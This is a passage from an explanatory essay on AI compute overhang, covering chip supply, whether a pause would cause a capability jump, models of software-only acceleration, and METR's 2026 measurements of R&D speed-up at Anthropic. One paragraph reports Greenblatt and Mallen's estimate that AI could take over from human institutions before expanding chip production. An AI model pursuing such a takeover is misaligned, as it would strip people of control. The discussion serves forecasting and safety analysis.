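The owners of an AGI could also use machines that weren't used to train it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts different kinds of chip into Nvidia H100 equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations each can do per second. (Calculations with 8-bit numbers are faster but less precise than those with 16-bit numbers.) Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If chips take three months to install, about 16 million of these were running by then.

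Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The capacity to run agents has grown faster. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that inference capacity grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If the total computing power of all chips sold grew 2.6-fold during 2026, it would equal that of about 50 million H100s by the end of the year.

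An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. The table applies the earlier estimates of a mind's hardware requirements to the 16 million H100s running at the end of 2025.

| What one mind needs | Minds the chips are fast enough for | Minds that fit in their memory |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes: 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, 100 gigabytes | 200 million | 13 million |
| Moravec: 10^14 FLOP/s, 100 terabytes | 160 million | 13,000 |
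| Sandberg and Bostrom, spikes of every neuron: 10^18 FLOP/s, 8,000 terabytes | 16,000 | 160 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical state of every part: 10^22 FLOP/s, 10,000 terabytes | 1 or 2 | 130 |

The smaller number in each row is the number of minds the chips could run, which ranges from one or two to 13 million. By Moravec's figures, the chips are fast enough to run more minds than Russia has people, but they have only enough memory for about as many minds as a small town has people.

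The memory column is based on the assumption that each mind needs its own storage. Copies of a language model can share one set of parameters, which is why the training machines could run so many of them. An AGI might work the same way. But if each copy kept learning and changing its own parameters, as people's brains do, the copies could share fewer and fewer parameters.

Estimates that start from today's models are higher. A total of 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second would be enough to run 50 million to 2 billion copies of Kimi K2.6 at ten tokens a second each. The GB200 and GB300 chips in that estimate make up only about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

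In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used forecasts of memory shipments from 2025 to 2027 to estimate the supply of AI chips, because fast memory limits how many chips factories can make. They found that these chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable current models. Working without a break, the agents would put in as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

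By AI Impacts' definition, a very large hardware overhang already exists if an AGI needs about as much computing power to run as today's best models. There is almost no overhang if it has to simulate neurons in detail. The abilities of current models make the first possibility much more likely.

### Are the chips already taken?

These chips are already in use, however. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. By May 2026, the price of renting a graphics processor had risen about 30 per cent since the start of the year, and Anthropic had reduced its customers' quotas at busy times. Companies were on course to spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output. AI developers may therefore have already used up the overhang.

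This is mostly true of the gap between the largest training runs and the largest that somebody could quickly arrange. In 2012, AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train. Titan, the fastest supercomputer that year, could have done that much arithmetic in half a minute and 300,000 times as much in 100 days.

The largest training run of known size was for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Running for 100 days at 40 per cent of their rated 8-bit speed, those chips could have done about 23 times as much computation as Grok 4's training run. All 16 million H100 equivalents could have done about 200 times as much, if anyone had been able to make them work together. Developers keep the size of their newest training runs secret, so the gap may be smaller.

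AI developers will also find it harder to grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and grow a third faster than the total each year. They would have about 80 per cent within five years, and after that could grow only as fast as the industry built new capacity.

The fact that data centres are already busy matters less for how many copies of an AGI somebody could run. A busy chip can be switched to a different program, so a company with an AGI could shut down its weaker models and use their hardware. It could also outbid other customers for computing power. The five AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest was used for work such as choosing advertisements and running other companies' models.

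In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent part of one data centre and all of another, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. A company whose AGI could do the work of hundreds of thousands of skilled people could probably afford many such deals. Location may limit it more than price. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China.

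High demand makes an abrupt change less likely, though. The chips an AGI took over would already have been running useful AI, so the world would gain only the AGI's advantage over that AI. In Shulman and Sandberg's argument, by contrast, the available hardware had not been doing comparable work.

The shortage may not last either. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20 per cent of the new computing power served paying customers at current prices, that share would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. But if the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices would probably fall before many chips stood idle, and a developer with a sudden breakthrough could then rent a lot of hardware cheaply.

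### Could better software open a new overhang?

The size of an overhang depends on how much hardware the software needs, so it can grow without anyone making another chip. If somebody found a way to run the same AGI with a hundredth of the computing power, the machines that could run 700,000 copies could run 70 million. The chess experiment with a 1994 computer shows that improvements of this size are possible, at least for some tasks. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that better training methods, data and network designs could make AI systems far more capable on existing hardware.

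Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, no other transformative technology has fallen in price this quickly.

So far, these savings have not left much hardware idle. When a model becomes cheaper to run, people find more uses for it, and developers use part of the savings for larger models and longer reasoning. Better software would create a large overhang only if it arrived faster than people could find uses for it, or if it made something possible that no amount of hardware could do with earlier software.

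The missing idea that Deutsch hopes for would be of the second kind, and nobody can estimate how likely it is by studying existing algorithms. Past progress gives some reason to expect smaller steps, since Grace found mostly gradual improvement and even the transformer gave small models only a modest advantage.

But after the first AGI, the number of copies could grow quickly without another breakthrough. *The Price of Progress* attributed a threefold yearly fall in the cost of running models to better algorithms, and the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. If both trends continued and a developer's own hardware grew as fast as the world's, its 700,000 copies would become about 6 million within a year.

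## Would pausing AI development build up an overhang?

If governments banned the training of stronger AI systems while factories kept making chips, developers would have far more hardware at the end of the ban than at the start. Their first training runs afterwards could use all of it, and AI might then improve very quickly, perhaps in a single jump. People who make this argument conclude that a pause could be more dangerous than steady progress, because safety researchers and the public would have little time to adjust to each new level of ability.

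Sam Altman used a related argument in February 2023 to explain why many people at OpenAI wanted AGI to come soon. He wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*) that takeoff would probably be slower if AGI came early, because there would be "less of a compute overhang". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it, and Altman thought a slow one would give people time to learn by experience how to make AI safe. He also suggested that the leading developers might at some point agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grows. Such a limit would itself create an overhang unless chip production slowed too.

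The AI researcher Nora Belrose applied the argument to a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She expected any realistic pause to cover only software, because graphics processors have so many other uses that banning research on them would be much harder politically. The computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, AI systems would run 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after a twenty-year one. Ending the pause all at once would then cause "a rapid and fairly discontinuous increase in AI capabilities". Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from such sudden progress, because it leaves people no time to watch how a system behaves and correct its faults.

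In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea of hurrying to avoid an overhang. They argue that using all available hardware doesn't guarantee gradual change. An AI that needed a large part of the world's computers might still discover methods that let the same computers run a thousand faster and cleverer AIs. The machines that trained an AGI could also run many copies of it, whether or not development had paused.

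They add that Altman later rushed to build far more computing hardware, and Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* makes the same complaint. This is a fair reason to doubt that concern about an overhang guided OpenAI's decisions, but it doesn't affect whether a pause would cause a jump.

### How large would the jump be?

The world's AI hardware has recently doubled about every nine months. If it kept doubling at that pace during a two-year pause, there would be 2^(24/9), or about 6.3, times as much hardware at the end. If the largest training run always uses the same share of the total, the first run after the pause could be about 6.3 times as large as the last one before it.

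Without a pause, training runs would also have grown 6.3-fold in those two years. The extra hardware therefore only brings developers back to the size they would have reached anyway, but the pause makes them skip the sizes in between.

The model also has to include software. If research at its normal pace makes each operation three times as useful every year, then without a pause, effective compute (the amount of hardware multiplied by the quality of the methods) would grow by a factor of 6.3 × 9, or about 57, in two years. The table shows the effects of different kinds of two-year pause. The lasting delay is how much later AI reaches any given level after the pause, assuming hardware and software both return to their usual growth.

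| During the pause | Jump in effective compute | Level after the jump, compared with no pause | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips grow as usual, all research stops | 6.3-fold | one-ninth | 13 months |
| Chips double only every 18 months, all research stops | 2.5-fold | 1/23 | 18 months |
| Chips grow as usual, small-scale research continues at half pace | 19-fold | one-third | 6 months |
| Chips grow as usual, small-scale research continues at full pace | 57-fold | the same | none |
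| No new chips, small-scale research continues at half pace | 3-fold | 1/19 | 17 months |
| No new chips, all research stops | none | 1/57 | 24 months |

If all research stops but chip production doesn't, effective compute jumps 6.3-fold when the pause ends, as much as it would normally grow in 11 months. Developers make up those 11 months at once but stay 13 months behind where they would have been without the pause. The jump is only a little more abrupt than usual, since a developer that trains a new model every nine months would normally see effective compute grow about 4.6-fold from one model to the next.

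Banning only large training runs is much worse by this measure. If small-scale research kept its full pace, AI would reach the same level on the same date as without a pause, but nobody would have any experience with the models in between. Full pace is an extreme assumption, because some methods only show their advantage at large scale.

Belrose herself argues that AI will progress gradually by default, because a network's performance improves more and more slowly as training compute grows. These diminishing returns would also make the jump in ability after a pause smaller than the jump in effective compute.

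Whether a jump is worth the delay depends on what safety researchers need most. If they mainly need time, a pause that stops research gives them more of it before AI becomes dangerous. Belrose thinks they mainly need strong models to study. She points out that before GPT-3, safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, and she considers most of their work from that period a failure.

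Ending the pause gradually would reduce the effect of the overhang, though Belrose is right that it can't remove it. Suppose a regulator capped the size of training runs during a two-year pause, then raised the cap until it caught up with the available hardware. If catching up took one year, training runs would grow 16-fold in that year instead of the usual 2.5-fold. If it took four years, they would grow fourfold a year. Belrose doubts that governments would keep to such a careful schedule.

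### Would chip production keep growing?

The 6.3-fold figure depends heavily on people continuing to buy more chips. At Belrose's rate, the computing power a dollar buys grows only 1.7-fold in two years. The remaining factor of about 3.6 comes from spending more on chips, which a pause would discourage.

Jeffrey Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) that if AI developers bought fewer chips, chipmakers would have less reason to expand and less money to design better ones. AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors and the only market for TPUs, Google's AI chips.

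A ban on training new models would leave people free to use the old ones. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates its proposal with an AI company that uses 64 per cent of its compute to make its models more capable and 19 per cent to serve customers. If the company moved the whole 64 per cent to customers, it could serve more than four times as much demand. Epoch AI estimates that demand is growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, customers would use up the extra capacity in about eight months if the company bought no new chips. Demand would probably grow more slowly if the models stopped improving, so chip purchases might fall sharply at first and then recover.

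Hardware would also keep arriving for a while after demand fell, because companies order it and start building data centres long in advance. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year to these lead times. These delays could slow hardware growth even without a pause, which would make any overhang smaller.

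A forum post, *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, argues that the recent hardware shortage is strong evidence that AI would not leap to superintelligence after a pause. Companies short of chips have no large unused stock for a better program to run on. However, a shortage also suggests that hardware limits progress, in which case several more years of chip production would make a big difference. The shortage is therefore better evidence about how much hardware exists when a pause begins than about how much would exist when it ends.

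If the pause also covers chips, the only overhang left in the model is from any improvement in software. Limits on chip production are therefore the most direct answer to Belrose's argument, although she doubts that governments would adopt them.

### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

Heninger looked for precedents in which a technology had a clear upward trend, was halted by an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then grew rapidly back to the old trend because an input had kept improving in the meantime. For AI, that input would be chips.

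He used two collections of data. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which record a technology's cost and the quantity produced over time. The other has 21 case studies from an AI Impacts project on sudden technological progress. Together they gave him several hundred graphs. He also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later fully allowed again.

The closest match to an overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Drivers set a few records from 1947 onwards, but speeds didn't rise much until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years. They didn't quite reach the old trend before progress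 stopped again. Heninger adds that few people put much money into the record. If it had mattered more, somebody might have built a jet car sooner, making the growth smoother.

The graph for optical fibre looks most like an overhang, but the technology itself caused the pause. The fourth generation of fibre needed three major changes at once, while most generations needed only one, so it came late and brought a larger gain. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts as physicists exhausted one design and invented another.

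Prohibition in the United States might have been a good test, since alcohol was illegal from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general became more efficient, but Heninger found no usable data on production costs. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

Readers discussing the study *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* on LessWrong considered the US navy between the world wars as another possible case of overhang. Its growth looks somewhat like an overhang, but the navies of the other great powers don't show the pattern, and a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation.

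Heninger therefore answered his own question with "No" and concluded that AI would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace after a ban. He suggested several reasons besides weaker demand for chips:

- Governments rarely lift bans completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced it a year later, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the halt.
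- Investors move their money elsewhere when a ban makes a technology look less promising.
- Researchers change careers and students choose other fields. Getting them back takes longer than getting the money back.

The study is weaker evidence than its several hundred graphs might suggest, because very few of them test the overhang argument. A good test needs a pause with an outside cause, an input that keeps improving during the pause, and a full restart. Only the land speed record clearly meets all three conditions, and in that case progress did jump.

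A reader of AI Impacts raised another difficulty. Many technologies may avoid an overhang because they are limited by research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause. But if AI is limited by computing power, that power keeps getting cheaper while AI research is paused.

Heninger's reasons are more useful than his count of cases. They show that a large jump requires governments to lift the ban quickly and completely, chipmakers to keep expanding, and researchers and investors to return. A long pause makes each of these less likely, but it also gives hardware more time to build up. For a pause of a year or two, most researchers would probably still be available and most of the chips already on order, so the simple model is a better guide than the history of other technologies.

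### The slowdown proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The statement asks for the ability to slow down, not for a pause, and it doesn't mention chips.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) explains why pacing AI development has been more popular than pausing it. He thinks halting AI and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder, whereas pacing means choosing a speed and adjusting it as conditions change. But slowing AI below the pace its hardware allows still builds up the same kind of gap as a pause, only more slowly.

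Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also supports pacing but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) are the danger of authoritarian states building AI first, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely. He wants to keep controls on chip exports. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also asks for three bills, including one on chip security, to address the worry that China would catch up. These measures could restrict China's hardware, but they wouldn't stop chips from accumulating in American data centres during a slowdown.

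Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. Hardware that doubles every nine months grows by about 11 per cent in six weeks, so any overhang from a delay of that length would be tiny.

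Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reports in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that, in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The result resembles the case in the table where small-scale research continues at full pace, because Anthropic's other research goes on during the six weeks and the company can make up nearly all the lost time. Lifland's estimate doesn't settle how abruptly dangerous capabilities would arrive.

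Larsen and Dean's proposal deals with existing hardware more directly. They want AI companies to publish how they use their compute, have independent auditors check the figures, and move much of the compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. The chips would stay in use, but a company could switch them back to capabilities research. If the company in their example went back from 15 to 64 per cent after two years, and its hardware had grown 6.3-fold in that time, its capabilities research would have 27 times as much compute almost overnight. A regulator could avoid this jump by raising the cap a few percentage points at a time.

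In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) sees accumulated hardware as an advantage. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and Parrack argues that it could slow down and then catch up quickly by using those chips to run more AI researchers and experiments. Belrose worries about the same rapid catch-up, but Parrack expects the country that slowed down to control it.

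Of these proposals, only Plan A, an international agreement that Lifland favours, limits the growth of hardware. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a scenario in which countries hold growth to one doubling a year by issuing and trading permits for computing power. At that rate, hardware would grow fourfold during a two-year pause instead of 6.3-fold. The permit system would help more than the slower growth, because governments could tighten it when they slowed AI down and loosen it gradually afterwards. The plan's authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

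## Can AI research speed up while hardware stands still?

If factories stopped making chips, AI could still improve through better software, and AI systems now write a lot of that software. Better software would let the existing chips run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, which could then improve the software again. Progress might therefore accelerate without new hardware. Greenblatt and Mallen, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, use the term "software-only singularity" for the case where progress keeps accelerating while the computing power available for research stays fixed.

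AI research may fail to speed up on fixed hardware for two reasons. The difficulty of finding good ideas may grow faster than the number of AI researchers, and those researchers may not be able to test their ideas without more computers.

### A model of the feedback loop

Let *A* be the level of software, measured by how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do. If *A* doubles, chips that could run 700,000 copies of an AI can run 1.4 million. Let *L* be the amount of research labour, whether people or AIs supply it. A common model of research is:

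growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

- *c* is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* lowers the growth rate by 29 per cent for the same amount of labour.

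If AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips, *L* rises in proportion to *A*, because better software lets the same chips do more research. Substituting *A* for *L* makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is larger than 1.

The table shows what happens if λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of *A* takes three months.

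| *r* | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.6 months | 50 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 1.6 months | 22 months |
| 2 | 2 weeks | 14 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. With *r* at 0.8, the software still reaches that level, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If *r* stayed above 1 forever, *A* would become infinite on a definite date. The formula must break down at some point, because no program can use less computing than the task requires.

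### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate *r* from history if software (*A*) and labour (*L*) have both grown at steady rates. *A* grows steadily only if *L*^λ and *A*^β grow at the same rate, so *r* is the number of times software doubled for each doubling of labour.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, estimates *r* for several kinds of software. The estimate for computer vision is about 1.4, and the others range from about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish to about 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

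Tom Davidson of Forethought started from the figure for computer vision and doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable AIs, which are worth more than extra copies of existing ones. He raised it to about 4 to account for better prompting, tools and fine-tuning. He then lowered it, because with fixed hardware researchers could no longer run more experiments each year or try methods that work only at larger scales, and because the easiest improvements may run out. Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden later published a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. They thought there was about a 60 per cent chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one.

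In the discussion under his post with Mallen, Greenblatt made a separate estimate from language models. He thought researchers with a tenth of the computing power would work about 2.5 times more slowly. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, this suggests that research output is proportional to compute^0.4 × labour^0.6. He also estimated that compute available for research was growing about fourfold a year, and that labour, after allowing for duplicated work, was growing about 1.6-fold.

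Together these inputs raise research output by 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6, or about 2.3-fold a year. If software improves 3.5-fold a year, it doubles 1.5 times for each doubling of research output. But with fixed hardware only labour can grow, and its exponent is 0.6, so *r* is 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9. Greenblatt's first calculation gave a higher figure, but a reader found an error in it. If software improves fourfold a year, *r* is almost exactly 1.

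That calculation treats a doubling of training efficiency as equal to a doubling of labour. Greenblatt later thought it might be worth two doublings of labour, for the same reason that led Davidson to double his figure, which would make *r* about 1.8. Whether progress accelerates or slows therefore depends on a conversion rate that nobody has measured well. Greenblatt gave a software-only singularity about a 50 per cent chance of being possible, which is reasonable given these numbers.

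Researchers' computers became much faster over the years that the historical estimates cover, so estimates that count only people overstate how much of the progress came from them. Greenblatt's version accounts for the faster computers, but his exponents come from guesses and informal polls.

### Thorstad's doubts

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI could keep accelerating for long. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that people who predict such growth need very strong evidence and have not supplied it. He points out that research tends to get harder. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

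Progress can outpace the growth in labour even when ideas are getting much harder to find, as this example shows. Labour rose 18-fold over four decades, a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That makes *r* about 5 in the model above.

Thorstad has a better objection to the assumption that more computing gives proportionally more intelligence. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, each doubling of computing has brought only a roughly constant gain in performance. If AI research works the same way, doubling *A* may not double the useful labour. But a constant gain may not be small. A 100-point lead in chess rating is as much of an advantage between strong players as between weak ones, and there is no obvious way to convert rating points into a researcher's value.

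A short period of acceleration would not show that growth can continue through many factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden's middle figure for *r* is 1.2, so acceleration would end if *r* fell by a sixth, to 1.

*L* may also fail to keep up with *A* because some research tasks still need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology. AIs do more research per unit of computing, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. If research requires every task and people must do a tenth of the work, research can speed up at most tenfold, even if AIs do the rest instantly. A larger speedup requires AIs that can take over the remaining tenth.

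### Can labour replace experiments?

The main objection to a software-only singularity is that AI researchers need compute to run experiments. Goertzel complained that slow machines had held back trial runs, and a million AI researchers sharing today's chips might face the same problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also lists shortages of compute for training and for running the AI researchers as possible bottlenecks.

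How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Take research that gives equal weight to labour *L* and experimental compute *K*, both starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, research output is:

2*KL*/(*K* + *L*)

If *K* stays at 1 and *L* rises to 10, output rises to 20/11, or about 1.8. If *L* rises to 1,000, output is about 1.998, and no amount of labour can raise it to 2. With an elasticity of 1, the formula is √(*KL*), so a thousandfold rise in labour multiplies output by about 32.

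| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how this affects the feedback loop. If the elasticity is above 1, growth accelerates whenever *r* exceeds 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, *r* must be larger because fixed compute reduces the benefit. With equal weights, *r* must exceed 2, which is in the upper part of Davidson and Houlden's range.

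If the elasticity is below 1, the acceleration eventually stops whatever the value of *r*, unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could set off the same explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Even with an elasticity below 1, research could speed up a lot. At 0.8, AI labour could make research up to 16 times as productive before the shortage of experiments stopped the gains. That limit might not matter to a company that could do several years' research in a few months.

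### What AI companies' spending suggests

Nobody has run an experiment to measure this elasticity, so Whitfill and Wu inferred it from what AI companies bought. When computing gets cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company can use more of it per researcher. If a 1 per cent change in relative prices leads to a 2.6 per cent change in computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2.6. They collected 27 observations of wages, headcounts and computing prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

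They analysed the data in two ways. The first measured experimental compute in FLOP and gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour an excellent substitute for compute. The second counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model, and gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

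The results differ because the price of a FLOP fell while models grew much larger. If a FLOP falls to a quarter of its price and the largest training run becomes 100 times larger, an experiment of that size costs 25 times as much. Measured in FLOP, compute became cheaper and companies bought more of it, as one would expect if it could replace researchers. But the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which they would do only if researchers were a poor replacement for them.

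One reason to doubt the optimistic result is that adding the size of the largest training run to the analysis changed the estimate drastically. If FLOP were the right measure, it should have made no difference. But the pessimistic result depends on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each company used for experiments, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of full-size experiments a company could run stayed the same for a decade. They warn that the pessimistic estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed. With such data, the study is more useful for identifying what to measure than for predicting whether compute will be the bottleneck.

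### Smaller experiments and better choices

Much depends on whether researchers need full-size experiments. If they can predict the result of a large run from one a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many tests on the same chips. Researchers already use small runs to predict the results of larger ones. If AIs learned to predict from even smaller runs, they could do more experiments each year without new chips, which would further weaken the objection that hardware limits research.

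AI researchers could also think harder before each run, find errors in the code, stop hopeless runs early and choose the experiments they would learn most from. A laboratory that tests 100 ideas to find a good one needs only a tenth of the compute if better judgement rules out 90 of the failures. Some improvements need no large run, because a programmer can check in moments whether code is faster. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and tests programs, found better algorithms that cut the training time of a language model by 1 per cent.

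Davidson also replies that companies have probably not been able to run many more full-size experiments than before, because the largest training run has grown quickly along with experimental compute. Software has kept improving anyway. If hardware stopped growing, the largest run would stop growing too, and companies could still run about as many full-size experiments as they do now.

Small experiments can mislead, though. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older designs is modest in small models, so a researcher limited to small runs might have discarded the transformer. Also, once AIs had explored what works at the existing scale, they would have no larger scale at which to look for new methods.

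Greenblatt and Mallen think people should focus less on whether growth would be explosive and more on whether AI could become powerful enough to take over from human institutions before it had greatly increased chip production. A one-time speed-up, a large algorithmic advance, or buying more of the chips that factories already make might be enough. They put the chance that this is possible at about 75 per cent if AIs surpass the best human experts before 2040, and the chance that it happens at about 60 per cent. A sceptical reader replied that AI had always advanced by scaling hardware, algorithms and spending together. Hardware had always been the slower part, so the reader saw no reason why algorithms would suddenly pull ahead.

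### METR's measurements at Anthropic

In 2026, companies began to measure how much AI was already speeding up their research, and the early figures were low. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast at the leading companies but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain was smaller because engineers do only part of the research work, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only one source of AI progress.

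The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff studied Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

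The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one. Since October 2025, the company's models had gained points at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities.

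METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic had not released. These models make it much harder to argue that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no change in the underlying pace. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could make that argument from the public models alone. He adds that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

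Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But AI could not yet make very important contributions on its own to the central parts of model training. Other causes had probably also contributed to the faster progress of late 2025.

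Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that the company removed most of the evidence behind its conclusions. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which are needed to estimate *r* or the elasticity of substitution. The published figures also come from tests with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on some of them.

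### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the unpublished version as less definite. That version included figures from which METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the doubling threshold in July.

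In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic and METR therefore roughly agree on the pace, but Anthropic has not said that its existing models alone have doubled it.

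### AI labour or added compute?

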